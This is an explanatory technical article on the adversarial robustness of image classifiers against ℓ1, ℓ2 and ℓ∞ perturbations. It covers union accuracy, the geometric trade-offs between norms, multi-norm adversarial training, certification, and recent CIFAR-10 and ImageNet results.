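The radii in the table differ too much for a ranking of the norms. Under ℓ2, smoothing from 2019 still certifies more of ImageNet at radius 1 than the 2026 Lipschitz network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and each certificate takes far more computation. The ℓ2 results also imply ℓ∞ results at smaller radii. An ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius about 1.9/255, so LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8 per cent at that ℓ∞ radius.

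*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher ℓ1 figures for CIFAR-10 on a small Jetson computer, with 83.8 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 75.7 per cent at 3. The method approximates the network as linear near each input, so the figures are proved only if they account for the approximation error.

Adding training data can raise certified accuracy without any change in the norm or the proof. Hu and colleagues raised a LipNeXt network's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent by adding generated images to the training data, without changing the network's size. The earlier figure was therefore not a limit on ℓ2 robustness.

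Accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench kept 87.28 per cent accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 55.8 per cent at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. These are different networks, so the gap does not measure how many harmful changes the attacks missed. The RobustBench network may be robust in ways that no current method can prove, and the constraints that make LipNeXt's robustness provable may also make it less accurate.

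## Can one classifier be robust to all three sets?

Most training methods and certificates cover one set at a time, but an attacker can use the others. *Union accuracy* is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in each of the three sets, so it measures robustness to an attacker who can pick a different norm for each input. It cannot exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it is lower if some inputs that withstand that norm fail under another.

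### When a change of norm reorders the inputs

For a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every input's distance to the boundary by the same factor, because only the dual norm of w changes. The earlier weights (4, 3) have dual norms 4, 5 and 7 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1 flips the same predictions as an ℓ2 attack of radius 1.4 or an ℓ1 attack of radius 1.75.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots a classifier's error under attack against the perturbation radius and proves that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve. A linear classifier's union accuracy therefore equals its lowest single-norm accuracy, because every input misclassified under any of the sets is also misclassified under the set with the largest ε‖w‖\*.

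When the boundary is curved, the order of inputs by distance to it can change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of the parabola x₂ = x₁². Two inputs below this curve can both be at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it.

| Input | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

The curve is level above (0, −1), so the shortest route to it from that point changes only one feature. Near (1.21, −0.46) the curve slopes at 45 degrees, and the shortest ℓ2 route changes both features by 0.71. An ℓ∞ attacker can make both changes within a radius of 0.71, but an ℓ1 attacker needs a radius as large as their sum.

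With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.8 and an ℓ1 radius of 1.2, each attack succeeds on a different one of the two inputs. The classifier has an accuracy of 50 per cent under either attack and a union accuracy of zero, a combination that no linear classifier can produce.

### Two concentric spheres

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) compare the best boundaries for two norms when the two classes lie on concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii r₁ < r₂. They define the best boundary for each norm as the set of points equally far from both classes under that norm.

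Under ℓ2, this boundary is a sphere halfway between the other two. When their radii are 1 and 3, it has radius 2 and lies at distance 1 from every data point.

To find a point on the ℓ∞ boundary, place a hypercube on the north pole of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, r₁), and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. Let Δ be half its side length. Its centre, (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ), is then at an ℓ∞ distance of Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the boundary. An upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and a last coordinate of r₁ + 2Δ. Since its length is r₂,

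$$(d-1)\Delta^2+(r_1+2\Delta)^2=r_2^2,\qquad
\Delta=\frac{-2r_1+\sqrt{4r_1^2+(d+3)(r_2^2-r_1^2)}}{d+3}.$$

For radii 1 and 3 and d = 100, Δ is about 0.26, so an ℓ2 attacker who starts at the pole can cross the ℓ∞ boundary with a change of that length, but needs a length of 1 to cross the ℓ2 boundary. In 10,000 dimensions, Δ is 0.028. By the theorem, the smallest ℓ2 distance from the data to the ℓ∞ boundary shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. In experiments, networks trained with an ℓ∞ robust loss also became easier to defeat with ℓ2 changes as the dimension grew.

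The theorem was partly a reply to Schott and colleagues, who had attacked the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy fell to 35 per cent under ℓ2 changes and to zero when the attack limited only the number of altered pixels. Schott and colleagues said that the network had overfitted to the ℓ∞ metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell answer that it had done what it was trained to do, since the best ℓ∞ boundary can lie very close to the data in the ℓ2 norm. They add that Schott and colleagues' own models are specialised too. One kept 80 per cent accuracy under ℓ2 changes but 8 per cent under ℓ∞, and another kept 77 per cent under ℓ∞ but 39 per cent under ℓ2.

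For the spheres, the best ℓ2 boundary also has the largest possible worst-case radius under ℓ∞. This boundary is the sphere of radius 2, and no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.1 moves a data point across it. No boundary can have a larger worst-case radius, because the points (0.1, …, 0.1) and (0.3, …, 0.3) belong to different classes and differ by only 0.2 in each feature. The spheres therefore do not show that robustness in one norm has to reduce robustness in another.

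Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also conclude that, in general, no boundary is optimal in every norm. The earlier example with a positive point at (2, 1) and a negative point at (−2, −1) proves this more directly. The largest radius any classifier can withstand there is 3 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ∞. The point (−0.5, 0.9) is 2.6 from the positive example in ℓ1 and 1.9 from the negative example in ℓ∞. A classifier would have to label it positive to reach the ℓ1 limit and negative to reach the ℓ∞ limit, so no classifier, linear or not, can reach both.

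### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

In that example, a classifier can still withstand perturbations of smaller radius in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a harder case, in which no classifier does better than guessing against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations together.

Their inputs have one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but all d together can predict it reliably.

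Suppose d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, so η = 0.03. The table gives the accuracy of two simple rules.

| Rule | No attack | ℓ∞ changes, radius 0.06 | ℓ1 changes, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature by changing it from 1 to −1. The same budget can change the sum of the weak features by only 2, which is small compared with the sum's average size of 300. An ℓ∞ attacker can hardly change the strong feature but can shift all 10,000 weak features at once.

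Tramèr and Boneh prove that this conflict affects every classifier. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2η and an ℓ1 radius of 2, the average of the two robust error rates is at least one half, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves. The error against an attacker who can choose either set is at least as high as this average.

The bound follows from comparing two attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of a positive input by 2η, which gives the weak features the distribution they have in the negative class. The strong feature still equals +1 with probability p₀. An ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of a negative input, so that it also equals +1 with probability p₀. The altered positive and negative inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. The same holds with the labels exchanged, and averaging over both cases gives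 an error rate of one half.

The result depends on the radii. If the ℓ1 radius is below 1, the attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, and the rule that uses only this feature is 95 per cent accurate under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the result does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for images.

### Training on several attacks

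To train against several sets, Tramèr and Boneh attack each training image once per set. Their "average" strategy minimises the mean of the resulting losses, and their "max" strategy minimises only the largest. The two strategies can rank networks differently. If the losses under three attacks are 1, 1 and 1 for one network and 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2 for another, the second network has the lower mean loss but the first has the lower maximum. The max strategy matches union accuracy more closely, because union accuracy counts an input as an error if any attack succeeds.

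Multi steepest descent (MSD) combines the sets within a single attack. At every step it computes a candidate move for each norm, projects each candidate onto that norm's ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. The max strategy compares the attacks only after each has finished. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses MSD as a baseline and as the attack inside its own method.

All three approaches need more computation as the number of sets grows. Picking one norm at random for each batch of images takes less. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) train this way with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. One large network took 51 hours and 59 minutes to train on both norms, and 51 hours and 47 minutes on ℓ∞ alone.

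Tramèr and Boneh tested their strategies on 1,000 images from each of two data sets. On MNIST, the radii were 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞.

| MNIST training | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Average of all three | 97.3% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 76.7% | 49.9% |
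| Max of all three | 97.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 71.7% | 52.4% |

If one network could match each specialist in that specialist's norm, and misclassified the same images under all three attacks, its union accuracy would be 71.8 per cent. The max strategy reached only 52.4 per cent.

Part of the shortfall came from *gradient masking*, in which a network withstands gradient-based attacks only because its gradients don't help the attacker find harmful changes. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black. The ℓ∞-trained network learned filters that output zero unless a pixel exceeds a threshold near the attack radius, so small changes to black pixels have no effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but can't find these changes by following the gradient, which is zero below the threshold. The networks trained on all three attacks also learned to threshold pixels this way.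 They seemed robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks during training, but attacks that do not use gradients defeated them.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used only ℓ1 changes of radius 2000/255, about 7.8, and ℓ∞ changes of radius 4/255.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 16.4% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Average of both | 91.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
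| Max of both | 91.2% | 62.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

Here the max strategy came within about 5 points of the ideal 66.2 per cent and barely reduced clean accuracy. It scored 3.7 points lower than the specialists under ℓ1 and 5.3 points lower under ℓ∞. The networks trained on both attacks classified every attacked training image correctly, so the loss appeared only on new images. The max strategy beat the average strategy on both data sets, but by at most 2.5 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points because it was measured on 1,000 images.

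### From two balls to every norm

Training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can also protect against the norms in between. The reason is clearest for an attacker who mixes the two sets. Tramèr and Boneh let this attacker add a point of the ℓ1 ball, scaled by β, to a point of the ℓ∞ ball, scaled by 1 − β, for any β between 0 and 1. These sums form the *convex hull* of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both.

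For a linear classifier, such a mixture lowers the margin by at most

$$\beta\,\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty+(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1 ,$$

which never exceeds the larger of ε₁‖w‖∞ and ε∞‖w‖₁. Mixing therefore gives the attacker nothing, and a linear classifier that withstands both balls also withstands every change in their convex hull.

The hull contains a surprisingly large ℓ2 ball. Each squared weight is at most the largest absolute weight times its own absolute value, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁. Hence

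$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\,\|w\|_2\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\cdot\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1}\le\max\big(\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty,\ \varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big).$$

An ℓ2 change of length √(ε₁ε∞) thus lowers the margin by no more than the stronger of the two original attacks does. By the same argument, the hull contains an ℓp ball of radius ε₁^(1/p) ε∞^(1−1/p) for every p between 1 and infinity. Croce and Hein derive the exact radius, which equals this one if ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number and is slightly larger otherwise. The exact radius does not depend on the number of features.

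Without linearity, robustness to the two balls says nothing about changes that lie in the hull but outside both balls. Croce and Hein show that the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union alone has radius

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} .$$

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that leaves both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls changes one feature by ε∞ and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the others. For a CIFAR-10 image with radii of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, robustness on the union of the balls guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.22, while robustness on their convex hull guarantees 0.61. The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lies between these values, so whether robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations also covers it depends on how close the network is to linear.

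A ReLU network is linear within each of many convex regions. If the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls around an image both lie inside one such region and on the correct side of the decision boundary, their convex hull does too, and the image has a certificate for every ℓp norm. The regions of ordinary networks are far too small for this, so Croce and Hein add a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes the edges of the region and the decision boundary away from each training image in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

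They tested the result on CIFAR-10 with radii of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, and used existing verifiers to check each ball separately. The certified union accuracy was 35.4 per cent, and attacks showed the true figure was at most 36.2. Clean accuracy was 53.0 per cent, compared with 76.7 for an ordinary network. Adversarial training on all three norms kept 42.9 per cent accuracy under attack, but the verifiers could not certify the union for any image. On MNIST, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty gave 79.2 per cent certified union accuracy and 97.0 per cent clean accuracy.

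One large ℓ2 certificate could cover all three sets instead, as Yan and colleagues show for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. But the ℓ2 ball has to reach the farthest point of every set. An ℓ1 ball of radius 12 has corners at an ℓ2 distance of 12. If no pixel value can change by more than 1, the farthest distance falls to about 3.5, still far beyond the ℓ2 radius of 0.42 in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results.

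Attacks on trained networks suggest that the networks are close to, but not exactly, linear near the data. The max-trained CIFAR-10 network of Tramèr and Boneh had a union accuracy of 61.1 per cent against separate ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and 58.0 per cent against mixtures of the two. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts, which do not form a norm ball, reduced accuracy more, from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on another network.

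### What union accuracy costs today

Networks that lead single-norm rankings usually do much worse on the union. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks and found that their accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained networks were least accurate under ℓ1 perturbations.

Yan and colleagues trained the same network four ways on CIFAR-10, which gives a clear measure of the trade-off. The radii were 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The figures below are for sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

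| Attacks used in training | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 83.93% | 57.57% | 63.78% | 24.87% | 24.86% |
| ℓ2 | 87.95% | 29.34% | 67.50% | 29.27% | 24.23% |
| ℓ∞ | 80.53% | 10.43% | 60.30% | 46.08% | 10.43% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 78.75% | 52.77% | 64.64% | 40.98% | 40.64% |

Training on both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks raised union accuracy by about 16 points over the best single-norm network. The resulting network was 4.8 points less accurate under ℓ1 attacks and 5.1 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than the networks trained on those norms alone, and it lost between 1.8 and 9.2 points of clean accuracy. Although it was not trained on ℓ2 attacks, its accuracy under them was within 3 points of that of the network trained on ℓ2 alone. This is consistent with the geometry, since the convex hull of the two training balls contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

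The ℓ2 specialist's union accuracy was 5 points below its accuracy under either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks, its two weak norms. So some images that withstood ℓ1 attacks must have failed under ℓ∞, and some that withstood ℓ∞ attacks must have failed under ℓ1, as with the two inputs below the parabola. For the network trained on both norms, nearly every image that failed under any attack also failed under ℓ∞.

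The benefit of combined training varies with the architecture. A vision transformer (ViT-B) trained by ordinary gradient descent on ℓ∞ attacks alone had a union accuracy of 28.10 per cent, and adding ℓ1 attacks raised it only to 29.62. The result can also depend heavily on when training stops. A large convolutional network trained on both norms with the Muon optimiser had 47.68 per cent ℓ1 accuracy at its best checkpoint and 11.10 at the end of training. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so anyone monitoring ℓ∞ alone would have missed most of the drop in ℓ1 accuracy.

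The next table compares recent union accuracies. The networks differ in size and training, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Images | Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Clean | Lowest single-norm accuracy | Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 87.1% | 59.9% (ℓ1) | 59.9% | Jin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 78.75% | 40.98% (ℓ∞) | 40.64% | Yan and colleagues |
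| CIFAR-10 | 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 74.9% | 37.6% (ℓ2) | 37.5% | Jin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 58.34% | 19.71% (ℓ∞) | 18.23% | Zhang and Wang |

Accuracy is lowest under a different norm in each CIFAR-10 row, because which set is hardest depends on the radii. Even within one norm, networks specialise to the radius used in training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) found that a network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 kept 79 per cent accuracy at that radius but 29 per cent at 8/255. A network trained at 8/255 kept 43 per cent at that larger radius.

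Jin and colleagues obtained their figures by adding a penalty on correlated weights to *RAMP* (2024), which aligns a network's outputs under attacks in different norms. *RAMP* alone reached 59.1 and 37.1 per cent at the two sets of radii. In the same comparison, Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 method reached 56.4 and 35.6 per cent, so better training methods have added only about 2 to 4 points in seven years for this small network.

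The comparison also includes the method from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, which trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, well beyond the 0.61 that the hull guarantees, its ℓ2 accuracy was 25.5 per cent, about 10 points below that of the methods that also train on ℓ2. It had the highest clean accuracy, 83.5 per cent. With radii of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, the hull guarantees only 0.31, yet it did as well under ℓ2 as the 2019 method. A network can therefore be robust somewhat beyond the hull, although the geometry does not guarantee this.

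Zhang and Wang try to avoid the compromise by giving one network several sets of weights. They train one network against ℓ1 perturbations and another against ℓ∞ perturbations, then find a curve in weight space that connects the two through networks that are also robust. The best point on the curve differs for clean images and for each norm. The weights at four points on the curve become the "experts" in a few layers of the final network, and a small router selects one expert per layer for each input.

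An attacker can also make the router send an input to an expert that is weak against the attack. Zhang and Wang therefore keep only the points on the curve whose accuracy in their weakest norm is within 2 percentage points of the best such accuracy on the curve. On CIFAR-100, their network's union accuracy was 3 points higher than MSD's and its clean accuracy 3.6 points higher. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, its union accuracy was 39.65 per cent, compared with 35.84 for MSD, with radii of 75 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞.

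Figures labelled "union" can measure different things. *Generalist++* (2025) lists a union accuracy of 55.67 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network. This is the mean of the network's accuracies under ℓ∞ changes of radius 8/255 (46.24 per cent) and ℓ2 changes of radius 128/255 (65.09 per cent). The share of images classified correctly under both attacks can be at most 46.24 per cent.
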